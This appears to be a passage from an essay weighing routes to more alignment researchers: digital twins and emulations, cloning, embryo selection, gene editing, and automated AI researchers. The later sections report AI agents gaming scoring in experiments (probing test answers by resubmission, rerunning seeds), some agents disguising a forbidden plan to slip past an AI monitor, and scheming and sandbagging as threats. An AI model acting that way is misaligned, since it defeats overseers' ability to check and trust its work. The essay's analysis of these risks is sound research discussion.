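K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the goal, E is the new event and d is a small constant. The last term depends on v, the level of reward sought, multiplied by ξ, the probability that the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. If the goal and the event are both simple, the penalty can be small. The formula doesn't include the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events that the imitator has never seen, but Cohen and colleagues show that the benefit grows extremely slowly.

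They also trained a real language model this way and found that it exploited the imitator's uncertainty, with results they called bad but not catastrophic. To fix this, they propose an imitator that asks a person for help when unsure. This design has good mathematical guarantees, but nobody can yet run it without approximations.

Cohen and Hutter's argument does not cover the simple plan of fine-tuning the best available model on a researcher's papers if that model has already been through reinforcement learning.

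### Wyeth's plan to learn an emulation

Yudkowsky also objects to imitation because predicting a person is harder than being one. An alien actress who could predict everything you were about to do would have to be smarter than you. Training scores an imitation model on the probability it gave to what you actually said, so the model has to weigh everything else you could have said. Running a simulation of you once would give only one thing you might say next, and estimating the chance of a remark you would make one time in a thousand would take thousands of runs. Training might therefore favour a clever predictor over a plain simulation, and such a predictor could behave quite unlike you in new situations.

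Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, accepts this argument and tries to get around it. He notes that the extra difficulty comes from uncertainty. If the model's inputs completely determined a person's next action, predicting the action would be no harder than simulating it. So Wyeth would record the person's brain activity and other bodily signals and add them to the model's inputs, alongside the person's situation.

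With fresh recordings, the model could cheat by reading off a choice the brain had just made. Wyeth would therefore make the recordings gradually older as training goes on, so that the model has to work out more and more of the person's thinking for itself. He hopes that it would start out close to a simulation and stay close as the task gets harder. By the end it would be an emulation, learned from behaviour and brain activity instead of a scan. (He expects it to care at least a little about its original.)

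Wyeth insists on training this model from scratch. A large language model already has abilities that no individual has, and fine-tuning one could produce something much smarter than the person and only superficially like them. If training from scratch goes wrong, the agent probably won't be much smarter than the person it failed to copy. One commenter was already making approximate copies of people by giving language models very long prompts about them, and reported surprisingly good results. Wyeth warned that neither prompting nor fine-tuning was likely to produce an emulation that behaves correctly in new situations, which is also an argument against the simple plan.

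Wyeth thinks the biggest obstacle is the person's surroundings. The recordings have to contain everything about the outside world that affects the person. Otherwise the model will have to learn to predict the world as well, which again favours a clever predictor. The person would need to spend the training period in a very carefully constructed environment, and Wyeth doesn't know how hard that would be. The emulation would also have to keep learning as the person does, and he says we still need a good theory for this. Wei Dai doubted that this would come soon, since making models behave well outside their training data has been a notorious problem for years. Wyeth thought progress was faster than that.

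Wyeth also guesses that pure imitation needs much more computing power than ordinary methods to reach the same ability, and that the gap would widen as systems improve. A developer in a race would therefore have little reason to choose it. The plan makes more sense if governments first pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research. In that case, Wyeth imagines emulations doing alignment research perhaps a hundred times faster than we can.

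### Tests on real people

Researchers have tested a much simpler kind of imitation, called a digital twin, on thousands of people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin as a model built from one person's real responses and meant to answer new questions as that person would. Most of these tests put the person's information in a prompt and don't train the model on it.

The best-known test is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to imitate that person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects like politics, religion and family. The imitations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This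 was widely quoted as 85% accuracy, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the figure is relative. On the same measure, imitations based only on demographic facts scored about 70%.

Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, and report the share of answers that match exactly.

| Source of the answers | Match with the person's first answers |
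|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants, with the same information | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The twin with the most information gets about two thirds of the way from the accuracy of giving everyone the most common answer to the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers. That is impressive, but a conventional statistical method did equally well, at 72.6%, using people's demographics, their other survey answers and other participants' answers to the same questions. Much of the twins' success may come from knowing which opinions tend to go together rather than from reproducing how somebody thinks. The interview and survey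 answers did not improve predictions of how participants played economic games for real money.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues set a harder test and got much worse results. They invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to hiring algorithms, and compared 164 outcomes with the twins' answers. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748 and random answers scored 0.629. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal information and 0.746 with demographic facts alone, so the hundreds of other answers made almost no difference.

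The twins did somewhat better at ranking people, for example at telling who was more likely to share an article. The average correlation between twins and people was still weak, at 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for demographics alone. Most of these results used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, but Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version fine-tuned on the participants' answers. None did much better. On average, a twin's answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the person it was supposed to copy.

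The two tests probably had different results because Peng and colleagues' new questions were further from the original information than Park and colleagues' were. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the survey and the interview still both dealt with people's lives and views on society. Peng and colleagues deliberately used unfamiliar material, which is closer to what research involves.

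The twins were also too rational. They tended to answer perfectly when a question had a correct answer, and they lacked some well-known human biases unless the experiment was famous enough to be in the training data. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that twins behaved more like the perfectly rational people of economic theory than like human decision-makers. An imitated researcher who knew more than the original might be useful, but the extra ability would come from the underlying language model, so it is unclear why anyone would need to imitate a particular person.

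More data about the person does not reliably fix these problems. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the simple plan, because it gave models people's own writing. The models used a person's Facebook posts to fill in a 60-question personality test on that person's behalf. Neither including the posts nor adding more of them consistently improved the answers. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and Facebook posts probably reveal less about their author's thinking than research papers do. But *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about survey answers, and suggests that the difficulty is working out which of a person's earlier answers matter for a new question.

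These experiments measure survey answers, personality scores and simple choices, mostly from ordinary adults, and none measures research ability. A twin could predict a mathematician's political views perfectly without being able to prove a theorem, or might be good at mathematics despite getting those views wrong.

*MirrorMind* (2025) comes nearer to imitating experts. It models an individual scientist from their papers, notes and transcripts. It stores passages from these, summarises how the scientist's interests have changed, and maps the concepts and methods they tend to use. To answer a question, a language model receives the map, then the summary of the relevant period, then the relevant passages. The developers tested how well the system reproduced particular scientists' ways of reasoning, and whether it could use a scientist's background to suggest new research directions. They report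 that it goes beyond looking up facts and produces personalised scientific reasoning. But none of their four tasks gives the imitation and the real scientist the same unsolved problem to compare their progress.

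## The case for cloning and genetic enhancement

The main technical attraction of multiplying researchers biologically is that healthy children are good at learning, while emulations and imitation models may turn out not to be. Nobody has to work out how the brain stores memories, or how to train a model that stays faithful to a person. But a child takes about twenty years to become a researcher, and may choose a different career.

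Cloning would aim to produce more people like the best researchers alive, but some advocates of genetic enhancement want people who are considerably better. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), who worked on alignment before turning to human genetics, argues in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) that making AGI safe will probably require solving philosophical problems that no one now alive could solve in the few decades available. His goal is many people seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability. In a normal distribution, about one person in a trillion is that able, so probably no such person has ever lived.

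He prefers this to emulation because it starts with an ordinary human brain, which already works. He warns that a half-successful emulation might be a dangerous advance towards AGI.

### What a clone would share with the original

A clone has the same nuclear DNA as the original. Identical twins do too, but they also share a womb, a birth date and usually a home, so twins raised apart are the closest natural experiment to cloning. In 1990, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues published results from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, comparing identical twins raised apart with identical twins raised together.

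| Measure | Correlation, raised together | Correlation, raised apart |
|---|---|---|
| IQ (Wechsler test) | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Personality (average of 11 scales) | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Occupational interests | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The correlation between twins raised apart directly estimates how much of the variation comes from genes. By this estimate, genes account for about 69% of the differences in IQ, half of those in personality and a smaller share of those in what work people find interesting. The rest comes from upbringing, schooling, chance events in development and test errors. Sharing a home doesn't make twins' personalities any more alike. The estimates may be somewhat high, because separated twins often went to similar families and some had met before the study. The twins in each pair also grew up in the same decades, while a clone would grow up later than the person cloned.

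Suppose the original has an IQ of 160, four standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.69, we would expect a clone to score about 141, give or take 11 points. Roughly one clone in 23 would match or beat the original, more than a thousand times the rate among all children. Cloning would therefore be a very good way to produce clever people, if the correlation holds at these extremes.

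Cloning would be a less reliable way to produce research leads, who need research taste, persistence and an interest in the problem as well as a high IQ. A clone could lack any of these. The best counterargument comes from David Lykken, one of the Minnesota researchers, who proposed that some rare talents depend on a combination of genes that identical twins share but ordinary siblings mostly don't. If research taste works this way, cloning could preserve it even though nobody knows which genes are involved. But no twin study has measured research taste.

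### Cloning in practice

To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of one of the animal's cells. A team in Shanghai first cloned monkeys this way in 2018. Using cells from a fetus, they transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy macaques. Using cells from an adult, they transferred 181 embryos to 42 surrogates, and the only two babies born died soon afterwards. In 2024 some of the same scientists reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years, also made from fetal cells. Cloning an outstanding researcher would mean using adult cells, so the less successful experiment is the relevant one.

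In *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), GeneSmith, a writer and entrepreneur in reproductive genetics, says cloning is not safe enough for people because many cloned animals have birth defects. Cloning people is also illegal in many countries, including Britain, France and Germany. The United States has no federal ban, but several states do. GeneSmith expects that clones will always be too strange for most parents, even with genetic improvements.

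### Choosing the best of several embryos

Parents can already use a much milder method, embryo selection. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic makes several embryos, and a company reads their DNA and gives each one a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait such as IQ. The parents choose which embryo to implant.

The expected gain from picking the highest scorer is

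gain = e(n) × s × √R

Here e(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a normal distribution lies above the average, on average, in standard deviations. The standard deviation of IQ among one couple's embryos is s, and R is the share of the variance in their IQ that the score explains. In comments on *The practical guide to superbabies* (2026), GeneSmith puts s at 10.6 points. Knowing the prediction from Herasight, a company that screens embryos for IQ, reduces the uncertainty to 9.3 points, so R is 1 − (9.3/10.6)², or about 23%. For ten embryos e(n) is 1.54, so the gain is 1.54 × 10.6 × √0.23, or about 7.8 IQ points.

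Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom did the same sum in their 2014 paper *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assuming a much better future predictor.

| Number of embryos | Shulman and Bostrom's assumed predictor | GeneSmith's 2025 estimate | Sum from Herasight's 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 6 points | 7.8 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 10.5 points | 12.8 points |

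Making ten times as many embryos does not double the gain. Most couples will have far fewer than a hundred. Sarah Constantin (2024) reports in *Superbabies: putting the pieces together* that a typical IVF cycle produces about five. Five embryos would give a gain of 5.9 points if every one could become a baby.

The Herasight figures deserve some caution because GeneSmith now works there, but they are consistent with the 6 to 9 points that *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave for the company's predictor when it launched. *The “Smarter” Babies of Silicon Valley* cites a gain of only about 3 points, from Karavani and colleagues, but that study is from 2019, when predictors were weaker. Live Science (2026) published a warning that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before parents use it, and that companies are under little obligation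 to reveal the studies behind their services.

Parents also want more than a high IQ. GeneSmith shows a report in which one embryo has a slightly raised predicted IQ and a 9% lifetime risk of schizophrenia, and thinks almost all parents would rank that embryo near the bottom. Gwern's *Embryo selection* calculates that considering several traits together is better for the child. However, this leaves a smaller gain in IQ.

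A gain of eight IQ points would hardly be noticeable in one person, but it could greatly increase the number of exceptional people. If a whole population chose the best of ten embryos by IQ, the share of people above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 200, or about 36 more per 10,000 children. GeneSmith estimates that most couples will pay $55,000 to $150,000 for IVF and testing, so each additional person above 145 would cost roughly $15 million to $40 million. Most of them would never work on AI alignment. This makes embryo selection a far more expensive way to produce researchers than ordinary training, although the parents would be paying for it, for their own reasons.

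Four main companies offer polygenic screening. According to GeneSmith, only Herasight and Nucleus screen for traits other than diseases, and Nucleus has overstated its accuracy, which its chief executive denies. Herasight's standard product, which includes IQ, costs $50,000. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that experts are wary of the practice. It is legal in the United States, but Britain does not let clinics select embryos for intelligence.

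### Editing hundreds of genes

Editing can put many favourable variants into the same embryo, while selection is limited to the combinations that chance provides. GeneSmith estimates in *How to Make Superbabies* that the best of 500 embryos would have an IQ about 12 points above its parents' average, while an embryo with 500 edits would be about 50 points above it. The parents' IQ makes little difference to the gain from editing, because even very clever people carry thousands of variants that lower IQ slightly.

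Benson-Tilsen reaches a similar figure another way. Existing polygenic scores explain more than 12% of the variance in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is above one third. Raising an embryo's score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise its IQ by at least 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. To reach his goal of seven standard deviations, the parents would also need an average IQ of about 155, or the scores would have to improve.

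Both estimates assume that the effects of genes add up even far beyond the range anyone has observed, which must stop being true at some point. In 2023, GeneSmith and a co-author, kman, calculated that a genome with every favourable variant would have a predicted IQ of about 900, a figure they did not believe. GeneSmith cites the modern chicken as evidence that there is still plenty of room for gains. Breeders have made it about 40 standard deviations heavier than its wild ancestor, mostly by combining variants that already existed. Those chickens are not very healthy, which GeneSmith blames on breeders caring mainly about productivity. GeneSmith would keep the first edited children close to the natural human range.

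One objection is that natural selection should already have made any small change that makes people cleverer without a drawback. Benson-Tilsen replies that some drawbacks no longer matter, such as a brain that burns more energy, which was a burden when food was scarce. He also points out that evolution doesn't remove every harmful mutation, which leaves some for us to remove.

Making the edits is harder than choosing them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first children born from edited embryos, and there are now three. GeneSmith thinks He Jiankui's method, which injects the editing tools directly into the embryo, could make perhaps five edits before the embryo's cells have divided too many times. Hundreds of edits would require growing stem cells in a dish, editing them in rounds, checking the results, and then turning a cell into an embryo.

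That last step is the main bottleneck. A cell carries chemical marks that control which genes are active, and cells grown in a dish lose the pattern an embryo needs. Sergiy Velychko, a stem cell scientist, found a modified protein that appears to restore much of it. Many more mice grown from stem cells survived to adulthood with his method than with the standard one. He needed about $4 million to try it in monkeys and had not raised the money when GeneSmith wrote in early 2025. The record for edits in stem cells was then about ten.

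American law is another obstacle, because Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for heritable editing. GeneSmith counts more than a dozen countries with no ban and five whose bans have exceptions, mostly for health, including Italy and the United Arab Emirates. In 2025, the San Francisco company Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to research embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight told SynBioBeta that making many edits at once may be "quite a few years away".

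### Why cleverer people might make AI safer

A cleverer generation would contain more people able to build AGI and more people able to align it. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) argues that the net effect would favour safety. Causing a catastrophe takes fewer good ideas than preventing one, so extra intelligence should help prevention more. AI developers can also learn from many failures on the way to AGI, whereas he thinks the world gets only one attempt at making it safe. He also expects more intelligent developers to understand the danger better, and to find it harder to ignore warnings from people plainly cleverer than themselves.

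The first argument is reasonable if alignment depends on deep new ideas. The second is weaker because able people already disagree about the danger, and Benson-Tilsen concedes that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs. A commenter on GeneSmith's 2025 post added that we have no better way to motivate enhanced people than to motivate anyone else. A clone of an alignment researcher might prefer to work at an AI company or in an unrelated field.

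### The twenty-year delay

A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* estimated that an enhanced child born today would take at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. The leading advocates accept this. GeneSmith thought that AI would more likely than not take over the world before the first such children grew up, and that gene editing would matter strategically in perhaps 10% to 20% of futures. Benson-Tilsen says in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) that genetic enhancement of children is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years.

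He first replies that it might not, because AI models get most of their abilities by copying what people have already worked out and are still far behind at forming new concepts. AI's original research in 2026 counts against this.

His second reply works even if AGI probably is close. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that AGI arrives, and that enhanced people would permanently remove the danger once they were ready. Having them ready in 40 years instead of 50 would help in every future where AGI arrives between those dates:

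0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the benefit is still a reduction of about one percentage point in the risk of extinction. That would be worth a great deal of money, but this estimate depends on enhanced people being certain to succeed and on the yearly chance of AGI never rising. If the yearly chance stays at 5%, a child born today has a 36% chance of turning twenty before AGI arrives. At 10%, that falls to 12%. The first heavily edited children are probably years from being born, so their chances are lower.

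A long slowdown of AI development would change this. Benson-Tilsen argues that a pause needs something to wait for, and that having enhanced people a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. GeneSmith calls the project a backup plan in case a disaster or war delays superintelligence. The case for it as a backup plan is fairly strong, because the research needs only tens to hundreds of millions of dollars and would probably reduce disease even if it never produced an alignment researcher.

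### Editing the researchers we already have

Editing adults would avoid the wait. In *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, GeneSmith and kman (2023) proposed making alignment researchers smarter and asking them to solve alignment. Patients would receive injections of tiny fat bubbles, like those in some Covid vaccines, that carry instructions for making gene editors. The bubbles would have to get past the liver, cross into the brain and reach most of its roughly 200 billion cells.

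They estimated that the edits would do much less in an adult than in an embryo. About half would succeed in a typical brain cell, and those would have half their usual effect because many of the genes act mainly while the brain is developing. Smaller losses bring the total reduction to 79%, so the 30-point gain possible in an embryo with 2023 data would be about 6 points in an adult. They hoped for more than 100 points with 2,500 edits and genetic data from three million people who had taken an IQ test. A doctoral student they knew of had made several thousand edits at once in a single cell, but only by targeting a gene that has thousands of copies. The most edits to different targets they could find in human cells was 31, in an unusually easy-to-edit cell line.

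One reviewer rejected the central premise, arguing that brain development matters too much for later edits to help a lot. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations. He also doubts that adult methods would be ready any sooner than enhanced children, except with funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Billions of living people already provide evidence about which genes are associated with intelligence, but each experiment on an adult brain could take months or years to produce a single data point.

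In 2023 GeneSmith and kman found 17 clinical trials of CRISPR-based gene editing, none of which targeted more than one gene. They gave themselves a 10% chance of having a treatment ready for human testing within five years. By early 2025 GeneSmith was raising money to edit embryos instead, and by April 2026 had joined Herasight, which selects embryos without editing them.

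## The case for AI researchers that copy no one

An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does alignment research without being a copy of any person. Developers give their best general model tools, computing power and a research problem. If it does useful work, they can run thousands of instances. They don't have to scan a brain, collect someone's papers or wait twenty years for a child to grow up.

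OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023. Its new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to start by building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he co-wrote a 2026 report on an experiment with automated alignment researchers.

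The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives a good reason to aim first for an AI that matches the best human experts at alignment research. Building one safely is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence could do the same research. So anyone who thinks human researchers could align a superintelligence by themselves should also think they could safely build this AI, which would then speed up the rest of their work.

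### A strong model with a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves. A small model stands in for the people and a larger one for the more capable AI. The small model labels examples, such as which of two chatbot replies is better, and gets many wrong. The agents' task is to train the large model on these labels so that it does as well as if it had learnt from correct ones.

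The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels, and S is the strong model's accuracy with the method under test. If W is 60%, C is 80% and S is 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Then nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each had its own closed-off computing environment and a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. The agents posted findings to a shared forum, exchanged code and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per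 agent-hour, a tiny fraction of djbinder's estimate for an emulation.

The agents' methods were based on real ideas about the problem. One that scored 0.93 first searches the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones, without using any correct labels. It then gives more weight to training examples where this pattern agrees with the weak teacher. Finally, it adjusts the model to give confident answers that stay the same when the two replies swap places, since their order shouldn't matter.

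The human baseline is weaker than it seems, because the two researchers were adjusting old methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The researchers also worked only about a seventh as many hours as the agents, or about 112 between them, assuming eight-hour days. But at $150 an hour, the rate for human researchers in a later Anthropic experiment, those hours would cost about $17,000. The agents recovered four times as much of the gap for about the same cost.

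The methods transferred only partly to new problems. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which was still about double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training systems. It gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they queried the model too crudely, but they also say the agents tend to find tricks that suit one particular dataset and model.

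The agents also cheated, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics task, one ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose the most common answer, which was usually right. On the coding task, agents ran the programs and checked whether they worked. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. One agent changed its answer to a single test question, resubmitted, and learnt the correct answer from whether its score went up. The researchers disqualified the cheats they found, but when they closed one loophole the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours.

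When the researchers did not suggest starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, concluded that choosing research directions was the only meaningful thing people did in the project. That understates their role, since they also picked the problem, built the datasets and caught the cheating.

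### Ten faults and 28 human rivals

Agents may not need people to choose the direction either. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults of AI models, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each fault, five agents proposed ways to retrain a small open model and tried to improve its scores on several public tests. Each attempt had about half an hour on one chip. The agents reduced all ten faults, and the improvements also appeared on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

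For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. All had at least a year's experience and had written a paper on one of the ten faults. On average, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

Yueh-Han and colleagues acknowledge that this was not quite a fair contest. The human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents' methods also made all ten retrained models worse at following instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The check for lost abilities missed these declines because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

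In the most encouraging result, a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. With only 2,400 examples, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through all of Anthropic's training, scored 72%. However, the gap in ability was small (Sonnet 5 scored 156 on a common index of capabilities and Opus 4.8 scored 158), so the result is little evidence that a model could supervise something far more capable.

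Yueh-Han and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent re-ran the same model to get a higher score by chance. A few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI monitor that reviewed their code. The monitor was the same model as the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

### What AI can do in research now

The best evidence that AI can do deep research comes from mathematics, where a computer can check the result. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, so nobody has to trust Claude to accept it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million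 lines to 76,000.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours when the answers are checkable. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. The task length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

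In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of research tasks AI can handle in practice. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than any test and AI can manage only much shorter tasks. He also notes that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts.

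METR's results show the same weakness on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure to design useful tests is particularly worrying for automated alignment research, because Wen and colleagues expect that designing good tests will be the main limit on the field once AI can propose ideas and run experiments.

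The research group Epoch AI got similar results when it gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the standard for an employee on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a serious fault in an AI that reviews research. Still, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82%. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had put the leading models at 65%.

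Most of these weaknesses are failures of research taste, which human research leads also find the hardest skill to teach. Anthropic suggests that AI may be able to do without it, since agents that can run many cheap experiments might find by chance what a researcher with excellent taste would have chosen. This is plausible when a reliable score identifies the best ideas, as it did for the nine agents, but without one, having more ideas only adds work for whoever has to judge them.

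### Research that nobody can easily check

Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it. They can judge some research by a single number, such as a model's error rate. In ordinary science, people also have to interpret experiments, but new data and mathematical checks eventually bring most experts to agree. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, people mostly rely on thinking and arguing, and they often disagree for centuries.

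Much alignment research is ordinary science by this definition. Carlsmith thinks this part is even easier to judge than biology or neuroscience in some ways, because researchers can experiment on AI models at computer speed and look inside them. But some alignment research is conceptual, such as working out what could go wrong with systems that don't exist yet, or deciding whether test results show that a new system is safe. Existing experts disagree about which conceptual work is good, so it is unclear whose approval an AI should learn to earn. An AI that learns from people's approval may also learn to flatter their biases.

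Carlsmith points out that we can judge work by where it came from as well as by reading it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask about the authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed it. The equivalent for AI researchers is to study how they behave on problems people can check and to examine their internal workings for signs of what they are trying to do.

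He hopes that automating the empirical work first will make the conceptual work easier to automate, because AI researchers could run a huge number of experiments on ways of judging AI. For example, experimenters could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them. They could also train a model on easy problems, see whether it remains reliable on harder ones that people can still check, and use the result as evidence about problems nobody can check.

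Weak-to-strong supervision is research of this kind. Anthropic suggests that a method that worked across many subjects could help train AI researchers on vaguer tasks, such as planning a research project. The failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is a sign that the agents have not yet found such a method.

The plan is less circular than it may seem, because building an AI that is good at philosophy need not require much philosophy, just as building one that is good at physics need not require much physics. But people would still have to decide when an AI's good behaviour on problems they can check justifies trusting it on problems they can't. Carlsmith accepts that this decision is partly conceptual, but he is cautiously optimistic that people could make it without much help from AI.

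### If the AI researchers hold back

The plan becomes much harder if the AI is scheming, meaning it pretends to cooperate while pursuing power for its own aims. A schemer could plant flaws in its research. It could also deliberately do worse work than it is capable of, which researchers call sandbagging. Careful reviewers might catch a planted flaw, but they would have trouble noticing a discovery the AI never reported. Scheming also undermines the tests on easier problems, since a schemer could behave well on whatever people can check and badly on everything else.

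Carlsmith sees three possible ways to deal with the risk of scheming. The first AI systems capable of this research might not scheme. He thought it quite unlikely that the models available when he wrote were scheming, and he suggests giving AI systems limited, short-term research tasks that don't require long-term goals. If they do scheme, developers might be able to detect it and train it away. As a last resort, developers could use a schemer for work they can check thoroughly, while blocking its chances to escape or manipulate people. Carlsmith says that relying on a schemer should scare us, and that the first response should be to look for another plan, such as slowing AI development. He would use a schemer only long enough to learn how to rule out scheming in future systems.

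The cheating in Anthropic's two experiments is weak evidence about scheming. The agents cheated to get higher scores and, according to Yueh-Han and colleagues, were not trying hard to avoid detection. An AI that wanted to sabotage alignment research would have more reason to hide what it was doing.

### The same AI can speed up the race

Even honest AI researchers might not be enough, because developers can also use them to make AI more capable. Capabilities research has more clear scores to optimise, so AI may automate it sooner. Suppose alignment and AGI are both ten years away, and AI then makes alignment research 1.5 times as fast and capabilities research twice as fast. AGI would arrive after five years, about 20 months before alignment is solved.

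There is already some evidence of faster capabilities research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, which staff used mainly as an assistant. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and a sceptic cited in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thought too much was missing. The estimate also doesn't show whether alignment research at Anthropic sped up by more or less than this.

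Capabilities research is not trivial to automate either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. With up to $10,000 per attempt, the best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved on this by only about 1% and 1.5% respectively. People need roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so they were better value than the AI at larger budgets. Newer models may do better.

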